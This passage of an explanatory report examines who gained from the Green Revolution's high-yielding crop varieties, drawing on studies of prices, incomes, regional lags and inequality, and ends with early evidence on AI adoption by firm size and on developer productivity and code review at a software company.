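The model takes population growth as given, borrows its elasticities from other studies, and does not calculate what would have happened to wages or to markets outside farming. Evenson also explains that the baseline was originally a forecast, which the researchers used to look backwards after checking that it was consistent with their estimates of past growth. Governments facing prices this high might also have built more irrigation or found other ways to grow food.

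A separate simulation removed only the international centres' contribution and assumed that national breeding programmes would have compensated by producing 25 to 50 percent more varieties of their own. Food prices in this simulation were 18 to 21 percent higher. The centres accounted for a large part of the fall in prices, but national breeders would have achieved much of it without them.

### When prices fall more than costs

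Cheaper grain helped buyers almost everywhere, but for farmers, Evenson concludes, what matters is whether their costs fell by more than the price.

Suppose the world price falls by 12.5, as in the first section's example. A farmer whose new variety cuts costs by 20 per unit gains 7.5. Another farmer, whose soil suits the available varieties less well, saves only 8 by adopting one. That farmer loses 4.5, but would have lost 12.5 with the old variety. The number of adopters counted in a survey can therefore be higher than the number of farmers who benefited.

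Even the first farmer may not keep the gain for long. Evenson argues that if costs fall by more than the price, farmers plant the crop in new places until the price has fallen by as much as costs. This resembles Cochrane's treadmill, but on a world scale.

Farmers who get a technology late can lose income for years while they wait. Evenson and Gollin give the example of hybrid maize in the United States, which farmers in Alabama first planted about 20 years after farmers in Iowa. The early hybrids did not suit Alabama, so breeders had to develop ones that did. In the meantime, falling costs in other states pushed down the price Alabama farmers got for their maize.

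Evenson describes many of the world's poorest farm families as "technologically trapped". They have few crop varieties suited to their land and few chances of other work, and the price of what they sell keeps falling. Low prices also make it less worthwhile to invest in irrigation and plant breeding, which these families would need to lower their costs. Falling prices can therefore help poor families in cities eat while keeping poor farming families from catching up.

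### Did cheap food help all of the poor?

Lipton and Longhurst (1985), in *Modern Varieties, International Agricultural Research, and the Poor*, accept that poor consumers gained more clearly than any other group, but argue that researchers had become too optimistic about the total effect. Most poor farmers in South Asia and Africa still lived outside the areas where high-yielding varieties grew well. When Punjab sold more wheat, the price fell for farmers in Madhya Pradesh, a much poorer Indian state. Rice from Central Luzon likewise lowered the price for farmers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Lipton and Longhurst think these farmers "probably" lost as producers.

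Their families did not necessarily all become poorer, since many bought more grain than they sold. The families most at risk were poor ones that depended on selling grain and had no suitable HYVs. Neither the Colombian study nor the world simulations show how many such families there were.

In many countries, extra grain also replaced imports or went into government stocks, so people did not have much more to eat. Lipton and Longhurst blame this mainly on the poor having gained too little income to buy the additional food. If a country grows its own grain instead of importing it at the same price, its farmers and trade balance benefit, but a labourer buying rice may notice no difference. Governments could also keep harvests from determining food prices by holding prices up for farmers or down for townspeople.

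Lipton and Longhurst's most serious objection is that when food becomes cheaper and many people are looking for work, employers can pay less and still find enough workers. They name Scobie and Posada's work among the studies that overlook this. Suppose a labourer earns 100 and spends 50 on rice, and the price of rice falls by a fifth. The same rice now costs 40, so the labourer is 10 better off. But if the employer can then cut the wage to 90, the labourer can buy only what he could before, and the employer gains the 10.

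Scobie and Posada wrote that cheap rice reduced the pressure for higher industrial wages in Colombia. They saw this as an advantage because firms might then hire more people. New jobs would help those who had been out of work, but people who already had jobs would keep less of what they saved on food.

Lipton and Longhurst argue this but do not measure how much of the gain employers took. In North Arcot, where labourers had found other work, real farm wages appear to have risen on average even as rice became cheaper, so employers there could not take back all of the gain. Where workers had fewer alternatives, as in the landlord districts of India, more of the benefit of cheap food may have gone to their employers.

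## Asia and Africa: why some countries gained decades before others

Falling grain prices hurt farmers who sold grain but had no suitable new variety to plant, as was the case for many farmers in sub-Saharan Africa in the 1970s. India released its first semi-dwarf wheats in 1965, while Nigeria, the world's largest cassava producer, did not get its first improved cassava from an international research centre until 1984. Economists have used differences in timing like this one to estimate how much richer high-yielding varieties made the countries that got them early.

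### Release dates and crop mixes

A country with good roads, banks and officials would probably have adopted more HYVs, but its economy would probably have grown faster even without them. Gollin and colleagues therefore based their estimates on two things that governments could not easily change in response to the Green Revolution: the year an international centre first released an HYV of each crop, and the mix of crops each country was already growing in the early 1960s.

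The study compared crop yields within each of 90 developing countries, year by year, from 1945 to 2010. It compared crops that had high-yielding varieties (HYVs) with those that did not have them yet, and with nine minor crops, such as quinoa and taro, that breeders had largely ignored. A drought or a new road would affect both groups, so it should not distort the comparison much. Yields in the two groups followed the same trend before the HYVs came out. Ten years after a crop's HYVs were released, its yield had risen 9 percent relative to the others, and after 40 years it had risen 75 percent.

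The gains differed greatly from crop to crop. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Crop | First HYV | Extra yield growth (% a year) | Total gain by 2010 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1965 | 1.39 | 87 |
| Maize | 1966 | 1.41 | 86 |
| Rice | 1966 | 1.15 | 66 |
| Barley | 1979 | 0.98 | 36 |
| Cassava | 1984 | 0.68 | 19 |
| Sorghum | 1983 | 0.65 | 19 |
| Yams | 1990 | 0.63 | 13 |
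| Millet | 1982 | 0.24 | 7 |

(The estimates for yams and millet are too imprecise to rule out no gain at all.)

Gollin and colleagues then applied these gains to each country's earlier crop mix. HYVs would have raised yields by about 76 percent by 2010 in a country whose food crops, by value, were half wheat and half rice, compared with 13 percent in one with half cassava and half millet. The average across all the countries was 44 percent, assuming that farmers did not move land or labour between crops. Finally, they tested whether countries with larger predicted gains also had faster income growth, giving more weight to the gains where more people worked in farming.

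### What a ten-year delay would have cost

If the international centres had not bred HYVs, someone else would probably have done so later. Gollin and colleagues therefore estimated what incomes would have been in 2010 if every HYV had arrived ten years later. Income per person in the developing world would have been 17 percent lower, a loss of $1,273, adjusted for price differences between countries. In today's least developed countries, the loss would have been $392.

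In the poorest countries, $392 was 19 percent of the average income, so they did not gain less in proportion to their incomes. The figure for the whole group is larger mainly because it includes countries such as South Korea and Chile, which had become fairly rich by 2010. On these estimates, HYVs widened the income gap between the poorest countries and the rest of the developing world in dollars but not in relative terms.

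However, the 19 percent figure for the least developed countries rests on an assumption by Gollin and colleagues that incomes responded to HYVs in the same way everywhere. Their estimates therefore differ between groups only because crops and farm employment differed. Having many farmers raises the figure for the least developed countries, which also include rice growers such as Nepal and Cambodia. Across all the countries, a ten-year delay would have reduced incomes by 19 percent in the most exposed third and by 10 percent in the least exposed third, which includes Chad, Niger, Uganda, Ghana and Nigeria.

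### How far to trust the 17 percent

Before 1965, incomes in countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize grew about as fast as incomes elsewhere. Their incomes began to pull ahead about ten years after the first HYVs, roughly as we would expect if the seeds were responsible. Growth in the 1950s also does not predict which countries later gained from HYVs.

But most of the big rice growers are in Asia, where South Korea and then several of its neighbours built factories for export after 1970, while many African countries went through wars and debt crises. If Asian countries would have grown faster anyway, this method wrongly attributes some of that growth to HYVs. Gollin and colleagues controlled for climate, malaria risk, distance from the coast, trade and market reforms, and most of the income effect remained. Their checks did not restrict the comparison to countries in the same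 region, though, which would be a more direct test.

Their main estimate is 2.75. This means in a country where half the workers farmed, HYVs that directly raised yields by 10 percent would have raised income per person by about 14 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.5, so the estimate is very uncertain even if the method is sound.

Without rice, the estimate falls to 1.0 and is no longer statistically significant. Gollin and colleagues reply, fairly, that leaving rice out puts some of the biggest gainers into the comparison group, but much of the result still depends on one crop. However, because people in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Madagascar grew a lot of rice, their method also places those countries among the most exposed. All three remained very poor, so the result is not simply a comparison between Asia and Africa.

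The estimate also depends on which countries are included. Gollin and colleagues left out the largest oil producers and Botswana, whose economy depends largely on diamonds. With these countries included, the estimate falls to 1.5 and is not statistically significant, mainly because Botswana and Equatorial Guinea grew rich from minerals while gaining little from HYVs. Excluding them is reasonable, but an estimate is not very robust if two unusual countries can nearly halve it. An estimate of 1.5 implies that a ten-year delay would have cost roughly 10 percent of income instead of 17 percent.

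The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Suppose HYVs directly raise yields by 10 percent in a country where half of the workers farm and produce 30 percent of its income. The estimates imply that the country then grows about as much food as it would have otherwise, but on less land and with 45 percent of its workers instead of 50. If the workers who leave farming become as productive as people who already have other jobs, which is optimistic, national income rises by about 7 percent.

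The main estimate implies 14 percent. Smaller families account for about 3 points of the difference, because fertility fell in countries that gained from HYVs and each worker had fewer children to support. The other 4 points would have to come from better schooling, faster industrial progress, or some other source, including growth that had little to do with HYVs. The true cost of a ten-year delay was probably less than 17 percent.

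### Did better farms help industry?

Much of this estimated income gain depends on people leaving farms for more productive work. But Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, found that the Green Revolution kept people in farming.

He first studied 271 Indian districts between 1961 and 1981. He used a United Nations model of how much grain each place could grow with traditional and with improved varieties to predict where farm productivity would rise most. In those districts, real farm wages rose and more villages got roads and middle schools. But more people worked in farming, the urban population grew more slowly, and manufacturing employment fell relative to other districts. A smaller share of farm workers owned land, although this may be because more labourers went into farming rather than because owners lost their fields.

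These results do not show that India as a whole lost industry, because a factory owner put off one district by high farm wages could have opened in another. Moscona therefore repeated the analysis across countries for 1960 to 1990 and found a similar pattern. Countries that gained more from HYVs devoted more of their land and labour to farming and became less urban, and there was no sign that their incomes rose on average. By contrast, Gollin and colleagues found that farming's share of employment fell in such countries and that manufacturing's share of national income rose.

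Moscona's explanation is trade, and it draws on a 1992 model by the economist Kiminori Matsuyama. Suppose a country of 100 workers needs 100 tonnes of grain and each farmer grows 2 tonnes, so 50 people farm. A new seed then raises each farmer's harvest to 2.5 tonnes. If the country does not trade, it now needs only 40 farmers, and ten people can move to factory work. If it can sell any amount of grain abroad at a fixed price, the seed makes farming pay 25 percent better. Factory workers then have a reason to become farmers, and the country exports grain and imports manufactured goods.

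Income rises at first in both cases. But if factories become more productive as their workers gain experience, the trading country loses some later growth and may eventually be poorer than it would have been without the seed.

The evidence partly fits this account. Districts where more people worked in trade and commerce in 1961 shifted more strongly towards farming. HYVs also appear to have raised incomes in the quarter of countries least open to trade, while incomes fell in the more open half. This comparison covers only 72 countries, so the least open quarter is just 18, and several of the cross-country estimates are only weakly significant. India traded little with the rest of the world in those decades, so on this theory it was well placed to gain as a country, even though its most successful farming districts built less industry.

 

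The 2021 version of Gollin and colleagues' research uses the dates HYVs were released rather than where farmers adopted them, which largely answers an objection Moscona made to an early version. He also pointed out that the crops a country grew in the early 1960s may be related to how fast its economy would have grown anyway, and this problem remains. The difference in periods does not explain the disagreement, because Gollin and colleagues already find a large income effect by 1990. HYVs clearly raised harvests in the countries that could use them, but how much they added to national income is still unsettled.

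### Infant deaths

National income is also a weak measure of whether poor families gained. Infant deaths are a better one, because they are most common among the poor. A study led by Jan von der Goltz of the World Bank, described in CIMMYT's *High-yielding staple crops improve health and prosperity in developing countries*, examined more than 600,000 births in 37 developing countries between 1961 and 2000. It found that the spread of high-yielding crop varieties reduced infant mortality by 24 to 53 deaths per 1,000 births.

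That is a very large effect. In India, infant mortality fell by 97 deaths per 1,000 births between 1960 and 2000 for all reasons combined, from 164 to 67. A separate study of India, co-written by the economist Prashant Bharadwaj, also found that HYVs saved many infants.

Both studies compared children born in the same place at times when farmers there grew different amounts of HYVs, and checked that mortality had followed similar trends before the seeds arrived. This removes the effect of lasting differences between places, such as climate, but not the effect of other changes that came as the seeds spread, such as a new clinic. The clinic should count as a benefit of HYVs if better harvests paid for it, but not if the government would have built it anyway. CIMMYT bred many of the varieties, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the method is stronger than a comparison of countries,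 and the finding makes it hard to argue that only the well-off gained.

### Why African farmers waited

HYVs spread through much of Asia within about 15 years. By 1977–78 they covered around two-thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan. In 1981, according to figures Moscona collected, they covered 78 percent of the rice land in the Philippines, 75 percent in Indonesia and 71 percent in Sri Lanka, but only about 45 percent in Burma and Pakistan. Worldwide, across all crops, adoption reached 46 percent in 1990 and 63 percent in 1998. Sub-Saharan Africa adopted HYVs much later. According to Gollin and colleagues, scattered evidence suggests that adoption there rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades combined.

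Africa gained later than Asia partly because breeders started on its crops later. IRRI began work on rice in 1960 and had a high-yielding variety by 1966. The international centre responsible for sorghum, in India, started in 1972 and released its first high-yielding variety in 1983. That was 17 years after the rice variety, 12 of them because work started later and five because breeding took longer. The figures for cassava are almost the same.

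Breeding these crops was slower because scientists knew less about them. Wheat, rice and maize breeders could start with good plants from North America, Europe and Japan, where research had gone on for decades. Colonial governments had mostly funded research on crops such as sugar, which they wanted for their own industries and consumers. But work on these crops started later largely because donors chose to fund wheat, rice and maize first.

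African farmers sometimes waited even when a crop had an early HYV. Breeders released the first hybrid maize for West and Central Africa only by 1983. The first improved beans from the centre in Colombia came out in 1979, but African countries did not release any of the centre's newly bred beans until 1996. The dates in the table therefore understate Africa's delay.

Besides lacking improved seeds, most African farmers relied on rain, as did farmers in the Asian villages that gained least. Poor roads made fertilizer expensive and reduced what farmers earned from grain, so a plant that needed fertilizer was often not worth growing. Gollin and colleagues' comparison cannot show how much of the lag poor roads explain, because it compares crops within the same country, which all depend on the same roads.

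Farmers on difficult land in Asia also had to wait. *Impact Evaluations in Data Poor Settings* (Michler, Al Rafi and colleagues, 2025) studies a rice variety that can survive under water for five to 20 days and yields as much as ordinary HYVs when there is no flood. Bangladesh, where floods often destroy rice, first released it in 2010, 44 years after IR8.

### Other countries' pests

Even with adequate roads and fertilizer, a new variety may do badly far from where its breeders work. Economists call this inappropriate technology. *Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) uses the corn rootworm to illustrate how companies direct their research. The rootworm does so much damage in the United States that the biotechnology industry calls it the "Billion-Dollar Bug", but maize that resists it is of little use to a Kenyan farmer whose main problem is stem borers.

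Moscona and Sastry compared the pests and diseases that attack each crop in different countries. Research concentrated on those found in rich countries. The more a country's pests differed from those in the places that did the research, the fewer new varieties reached it and the less its farmers produced. Two countries can have similar maize pests but different wheat pests, so comparing how varieties of each crop move between them helps separate the effect of pests from that of distance or trade policy.

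The effect on output was large. In a presentation of the research, Moscona (2023) reported that output was half a standard deviation lower where the difference in pests was one standard deviation greater. Moscona and Sastry estimate that inappropriate technology explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in farm productivity between countries. This estimate depends partly on an economic model, and it leaves most of the differences to other causes, such as income, education and access to machinery. But it suggests that free access to everything rich countries invent would not be enough for poor countries to catch up.

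Public breeding centres in Mexico, the Philippines and Nigeria were partly an answer to this problem, because their scientists worked on the crops and diseases of poorer countries.

### Seed, fertilizer and maize in Rwanda

Since the 2000s, several African governments have tried to speed up adoption by subsidising improved seed and fertilizer. Supporters argue that many farmers cannot afford to try fertilizer, but would keep buying it once they had seen the harvest. Critics reply that much of the money goes to farmers who would have bought seed and fertilizer anyway, and that it would be better spent on roads or research.

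Rwanda, whose government has promoted both seed and fertilizer, shows how difficult it is to raise yields quickly. *Satellite monitoring uncovers progress but large disparities in doubling crop yields* (Fankhauser, Thomas and Mehrabi, 2024) used satellite images to estimate maize yields in about 15,000 villages from 2019 to 2024. The United Nations wants small farmers' productivity to double between 2015 and 2030. At recent rates of growth, Rwanda would achieve only 19 percent of that increase by 2030, and yields would double in only 6 percent of villages. Yields also varied widely, from 915 kilograms per hectare in villages near the bottom to 2,166 in those near the top.

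This is discouraging, but it doesn't show whether the subsidies worked, because yields did rise and nobody knows how much they would have risen without government help. The projection is also based on only a few years, which included the pandemic. The central estimate is that Rwanda would reach the goal 66 years after 2030, but the range is from 19 years to never.

Studies in Rwanda have found that maize yields can reach 4,000 kilograms per hectare with better pest control or more fertilizer, well above the national target of 3,063. But the highest recent village yields in any of the country's farming zones were only 2,913, so to meet the target, the average farmer would have to do better than the best villages do now.

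Fankhauser and colleagues also calculated how different ways of pursuing the target would affect inequality. If every village added 212 kilograms per hectare each year, the country would meet its target, and the best villages would harvest 1.6 times as much as the worst in 2030, instead of 3.5 times on current trends. The difference in kilograms would stay as it is today. Raising every village to the level the best are likely to reach by 2030 would eliminate that difference and bring the country 84 percent of the way to its target. It would also require spending most of the money in the places where maize has so far done worst.

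## What decided who gained across the cases, and why the studies disagree

Small farmers caught up with larger ones in North Arcot, the largest farms gained ground in India as a whole, and in Colombia buyers did better than any group of growers. The wider research on the Green Revolution is just as divided. In *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, Freebairn (1995) collected every paper he could find on how the new technology affected income distribution and counted how many reached each conclusion.

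Two later summaries give different totals. Hazell (2010), in *Rice in the Global Economy*, reports that 40 percent of 307 studies found that income had become more concentrated in the areas that adopted HYVs, 12 percent found that its distribution had stayed the same or improved, and 48 percent reached no conclusion. Kerr and Kolavalli (1999), in *Impact of Agricultural Research on Poverty Alleviation*, report that about 80 percent of 324 papers found worsening inequity. The inconclusive studies probably explain most of the difference. Without them, the share of Hazell's studies that found rising inequality is 77 percent (40 of the remaining 52 percent).

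Freebairn did not weight the papers by the quality of their evidence, so an essay counted as much as a survey of a thousand households. His count shows what researchers concluded, but not how large the changes were.

It does show that studies of Asia were more favourable than studies of other regions, and that Asian authors were more favourable about Asia than other authors were. Hazell adds that village case studies were the most favourable and essays about whole economies the least. Kerr and Kolavalli, however, say that Western authors who used case studies outside India and the Philippines tended to find greater inequality. Both could be true if those authors wrote only a small share of the case studies. Kerr and Kolavalli suspect that researchers on all sides stressed whatever they felt most strongly about. Freebairn thought that much of the variation between places was real and came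 from differences in policies and institutions.

### Why the studies disagree

Freebairn found that later studies were no more favourable than earlier ones, even though small farmers adopted HYVs later than large ones. This counts against the view that small farmers only needed time. Hazell replies that Freebairn's count left out studies that returned to the same place years later. He names three, all of which found favourable long-term effects on inequality. The omission matters because only a return visit can distinguish a change over time from a difference between villages. But three studies are not many, and Hazell led one of them himself, in North Arcot. Small farmers can also catch up in growing HYVs without catching up in income, as happened in much of India.

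Kerr and Kolavalli describe another return visit, to a village in Punjab that the anthropologist Murray Leaf studied in 1965, just before the new wheat arrived. At that time, banks and cooperatives lent almost nothing there, but by 1978 new cooperatives were lending to both large and small farmers. Labourers' families were also far better off. They had more days of work and higher daily wages, which included three meals, even though farmers had bought machines and migrants had come to look for work.

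Village studies and national ones also measure different gaps. Families in one village usually share the same roads, markets and climate, so it takes an essay about the national economy, rather than a village survey, to show that the whole village has pulled ahead of a drier district. The contrast Freebairn found may therefore be partly real, with incomes becoming more equal within some villages while the gaps between regions grew.

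Some researchers looked only at farm profits, wages or rents, and left out food prices or work outside farming. In India, Jaime Quizon and Hans Binswanger found that the distribution of rural income was stable even though land values had risen much faster than wages, once they included the extra days labourers worked and the much lower prices they paid for food. Hazell cites research from Bangladesh showing that rice became cheaper between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, while foods richer in vitamins and minerals became more expensive. A researcher who recorded only the price of rice would instead have overestimated what poor families gained.

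Population growth makes it hard to tell what the seeds did to labourers. According to Kerr and Kolavalli, farm employment in developing countries grew by about 60 percent after 1961, but the total workforce more than doubled. Suppose a district has 100 workers, 80 of them on farms. If farm employment grows by 60 percent while the number of workers doubles, farms employ 128 people, but the number who must find other work rises from 20 to 72. A visitor might well blame the new seeds for that rise, even though farms had added 48 jobs.

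Machines cause a similar problem. As early as 1973, Cline's *Interrelationships Between Agricultural Strategy and Rural Income Distribution* treated the seeds and mechanisation as separate policies, and named mechanisation as the one most likely to concentrate rural income. Many critics did not separate them. This was partly justified, because if a farmer buys a tractor with the profits from HYVs, the seeds are partly responsible for the jobs it replaces. Farmers seem to have done this more often in India than in the Philippines.

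Kerr and Kolavalli complain that relatively few of the studies they reviewed even acknowledged such influences. A good study would need data from before and after the seeds arrived, and from places with and without them, but hardly any early researchers had both kinds of comparison.

Osmani points out that critics also often mistook evidence of a widening gap between farmers for evidence that small farmers were getting poorer. If small farmers adopt HYVs, their incomes are unlikely to fall, even if large farmers gain much more.

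### People the surveys miss

Some people may have lost even where people gained on average. In the Gambia, women traditionally grew rice on their own plots. When a more productive technology arrived, rice became a crop for the whole household to work on, under the control of the male head. The women turned to other cash crops, such as groundnuts. If the harvest grew, a survey of household income would have recorded a gain, regardless of who decided how to spend the money.

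They can also reply that a later survey misses people who have left. A researcher who arrived in 1983 would not meet a family that lost its land in 1970 and moved to a city slum. In the five Philippine villages, for example, landless families were especially likely to leave.

We can check this with records of land sales, because they include the sellers who left. Osmani describes a study in which H. S. Shergill corrected the official records for 14 villages in Punjab's Sangrur district by interviewing the people involved. Sales had been rising by 7.9 percent a year before the new wheat arrived. After 1966/67 they fell by 1.1 percent a year, although land prices were rising faster than before. We'd expect the opposite if large farmers were buying out their neighbours.

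Osmani explains why poor farmers sell less land when its price rises. Most sell to raise a particular sum in an emergency, so a farmer who needs 10,000 rupees must sell two acres at 5,000 an acre but only one at 10,000. Better harvests also mean fewer emergencies. In Bangladesh, small farmers sold about 2 percent of their land in villages with advanced technology and 5 percent in backward ones.

These records are good evidence against mass dispossession of small owners, at least in Punjab. They don't cover evicted tenants or labourers who moved away, since neither had land to sell. Some people who left may also have done well, because a higher land price could pay for a shop or a move to a better job. We can't assume that everyone missing from the later surveys lost out, though we can't rule out from the surveys alone that many did.

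### Six predictions

The cases suggest that six factors decided who gained. The table lists each as a testable prediction, with the cases that fit it best and worst.

| Factor | Prediction | Best support | Greatest strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people use it in small amounts? | Small users catch up with large ones | Punjab, where farms of all sizes grew the new seed by 1969/70 | India in 1999, where the largest farms had pulled ahead of mid-sized ones |
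| Who owns the scarce complement? | Its owners get most of the gain | Asian rice villages, where wages evened out but returns to land diverged | North Arcot, where landless families' incomes grew at least as fast as large farmers' |
| Does the price fall? | Buyers gain most, and non-adopters lose | Colombia, which traded little rice | Pakistan, where the government controlled the price of wheat |
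| Does it use more labour, and can workers move? | Wages rise, even where nobody adopts | Thailand, where villages without HYVs paid about the same wages as irrigated ones | North Arcot, where wages rose although farms hired less labour |
| Does it fit local conditions? | Places unlike those the breeders worked for gain late or lose | Sub-Saharan Africa, which waited decades | Lampung in Indonesia, where even rain-fed villages grew only HYVs |
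| Who owns the technology? | If nobody can charge for it, users and buyers keep the gain | IR8 and the Mexican wheats, which were free to copy | North Arcot, where small farmers paid high interest to merchants and moneylenders |

This is a fairly weak test, because the factors were drawn from the same cases used to test them. Every prediction also has at least one case that fits it poorly, so none of them is a universal rule.

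The prediction about scarce complements has the broadest support. Kerr and Kolavalli state as a general rule that most of the gain goes to whatever is hardest to supply more of. In the Indian Punjab, farm wages grew only half as fast as labour productivity in wheat between 1970/71 and 1983/84. Workers were easy to find there, and in Punjab's Ludhiana district migrants did nearly 14 of the 19 days of work needed to harvest an acre of rice. Studies in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines found that rents rose more than wages.

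Labour may well have become scarce in North Arcot too, which would make the result there fit the rule. But the rule is useful only if we can identify what is scarce in advance, because if we decide after seeing who gained, it can explain any result.

Whether people can use a technology in small amounts depends on markets as well as on the technology itself. A family with one hectare could not buy a tenth of a well, but in some parts of India it could buy water from a neighbour who had a well, which made the well almost as divisible as seed.

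A technology may also come to suit places that it did not suit at first. Breeders later produced HYVs that resisted more pests and did well with fewer inputs. In India, the rain-fed area where farmers adopted improved varieties in the 1980s was larger than the irrigated area that the Green Revolution had first covered in the 1960s.

The prediction about ownership is the least tested, because public institutes bred the seeds in all the main cases. Testing it would require similar seeds that companies owned and charged for. Kerr and Kolavalli contrast HYVs with later crop biotechnology, which for-profit companies in rich countries controlled. Those companies focused on commercial farmers who could pay high prices, so private ownership affected which crops the companies improved as well as what farmers paid.

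### A check on the list

Renkow's 1994 review in *Agricultural Economics* arrived at a list of its own. It names five conditions that determine how a new farm technology affects a household when only some regions can use it:

- whether the country's market is open to world trade
- whether the household sells more of the crop than it buys
- whether it adopts the technology
- whether workers can move between regions
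- whether the government intervenes in prices or other markets

Trade and government intervention both affect whether the price falls, and regional adoption depends largely on local fit, so the two lists overlap a good deal. They are not fully independent, because Renkow also drew on the research in Colombia and the Philippines. The clearest omission from the six factors is whether a household buys more grain than it sells. Without knowing that, we can predict that the price of grain will fall but not which farm families will gain from the lower price.

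Renkow also shows how much it can matter whether the price of wheat can fall. He simulated a 13.8 percent rise in wheat yields in Pakistan's favourable areas, first with a flexible price and then with one fixed by the world market.

| Household in Pakistan | Change in income if the price can fall (%) | Change in income if the price is fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large farms, favourable areas | −0.8 | +5.9 |
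| Small farms, favourable areas | −0.2 | +5.3 |
| Landless, favourable areas | +3.6 | +1.2 |
| Large farms, unfavourable areas | −4.0 | +0.1 |
| Small farms, unfavourable areas | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Landless, unfavourable areas | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| Urban poor | +2.2 | 0.0 |

The seed and the farms are the same in both columns, so the difference in who gains comes from the price. If the price can fall, the landless and the urban poor gain, while even the farmers who adopt the seed lose slightly. If the price is fixed, those farmers take most of the gain. Pakistan's government controlled the price of wheat, so the right-hand column is probably closer to what happened there in the short run. But governments usually cannot afford to hold up a price forever, and when they let it fall, the gain moves to buyers.

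Ian Coxhead and Peter Warr's model of the Philippines also assumed fixed prices. In it, a 10 percent rise in yields raised landless families' incomes by 4 percent in both kinds of area, much more than in Pakistan. Renkow suggests that Filipino workers may have moved more easily, and he warns against applying results from one country to another. Landlords gained 7.5 percent in the favourable areas and lost 4.8 percent in the others. Small farms in the favourable areas lost 7.7 percent, which Renkow does not explain. Both countries' figures come from models, which also differ in other ways, so they are better evidence of what could happen under given conditions than of what did happen.

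### Farmers, regions and countries

There is strong evidence that small farmers eventually adopted HYVs, but only weak evidence that they lost their land to larger farmers. It is less clear whether their incomes kept pace with those of larger farmers. Osmani thinks the Green Revolution was good for the poor, but finds that the evidence slightly favours the view that relative inequality among farmers worsened. Even if it didn't, the absolute income gap probably widened in most places.

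The case that the gap widened is stronger between regions. Migration helped. In India, more than a million farm workers a year travelled from the eastern states to Punjab and Haryana for seasonal work. But Hazell concludes that migration rarely closed the gap, and regional inequality in India grew during the period.

Harvests clearly rose decades earlier in countries that grew wheat and rice than in those that depended on cassava or millet. The effect on the relative gap in national incomes is much less certain, because the estimates depend heavily on which countries they include.

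The record on poverty is better than the record on inequality. Hazell (2003) reports that 50 to 65 percent of rural Indians were poor in the years before the mid-1960s, and the share fell to about a third by 1993. Studies attribute much of this decline to farm growth and cheaper food, though they disagree about the size of the effect. Martin Ravallion and Gaurav Datt estimated that a 1 percent rise in farm output per hectare, measured by value added, reduced poverty in India by 0.4 percent at first and by 1.9 percent in the long run, as food prices fell and wages rose. Shenggen Fan and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent rise in farm production reduced the number of rural poor by only 0.24 percent.

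Many poor families gained, but not enough to cross the poverty line. Growing harvests also seem to have reduced poverty less as fewer of the poor depended on farming. In Pakistan, rural poverty fell quickly in the 1970s and 1980s but hardly changed in the 1990s, although harvests kept growing. By 2001–02, nearly half of poor rural households there no longer worked in agriculture.

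## AI at work: which workers and firms have gained so far

In Punjab, nearly every farmer was growing the new wheat within about four years of its arrival, whatever the size of the farm. Small American businesses have been slower to take up AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the months up to May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with less than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer. Over the previous six months, use had grown among firms with 20 or more employees but had hardly changed among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts Census data up to August that show much the same gap.

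Small firms lag even though a one-person business can subscribe to the same chatbot as a bank, which makes AI about as easy to buy in small amounts as seed. Part of the gap may come from how the survey measures AI use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, points out that a firm with many employees is more likely to have someone who uses AI. If one worker in ten used it, at random, about a third of four-person firms would have at least one user, compared with nearly every 250-person firm. In a separate survey of executives, Allen found that firms of all sizes except the largest were about equally likely to use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

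How much a firm uses AI may matter more than whether it uses AI at all. In India, similar shares of small and large irrigated farms were growing high-yielding varieties by 1970/71, but large farmers had expanded the area they planted with them much faster. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer parts of the business, such as marketing or IT. Firms that used it more widely also did better commercially, though this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

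### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers took up AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. They usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can check before it becomes part of the product.

In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, two commercial coding tools, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

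AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among co-workers whose AI use had not changed. They estimated that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the same time, so it could have come from better AI models or from something unrelated. Pull requests also became larger, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

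The first developers to adopt AI were already much more productive than their colleagues, just as the first farmers to grow HYVs tended to be better off. But the gains from adopting were similar at most levels of seniority. Pull requests rose by 27 percent among ordinary developers and by about 40 percent among more senior ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among managers, many of whom had written little code before, they rose by 86 percent.

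Gains varied widely with how much developers used the tools. The quarter who used them most roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5 to 26 percent, and light users gained nothing. Some of this difference may exist because productive people have more work to give an AI. Still, the average gain changed fairly little after the first month, so a developer who starts late can probably catch up quickly by using the tools a lot.

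The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of more than $10,000 a year. The company set no spending limit, but a small firm might well have to. Many small Indian farmers similarly had trouble paying for enough fertilizer.

### Checking the work

The company's developers were writing code faster than their colleagues could check it. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

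Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, because many who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, to agents that can work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting them all.

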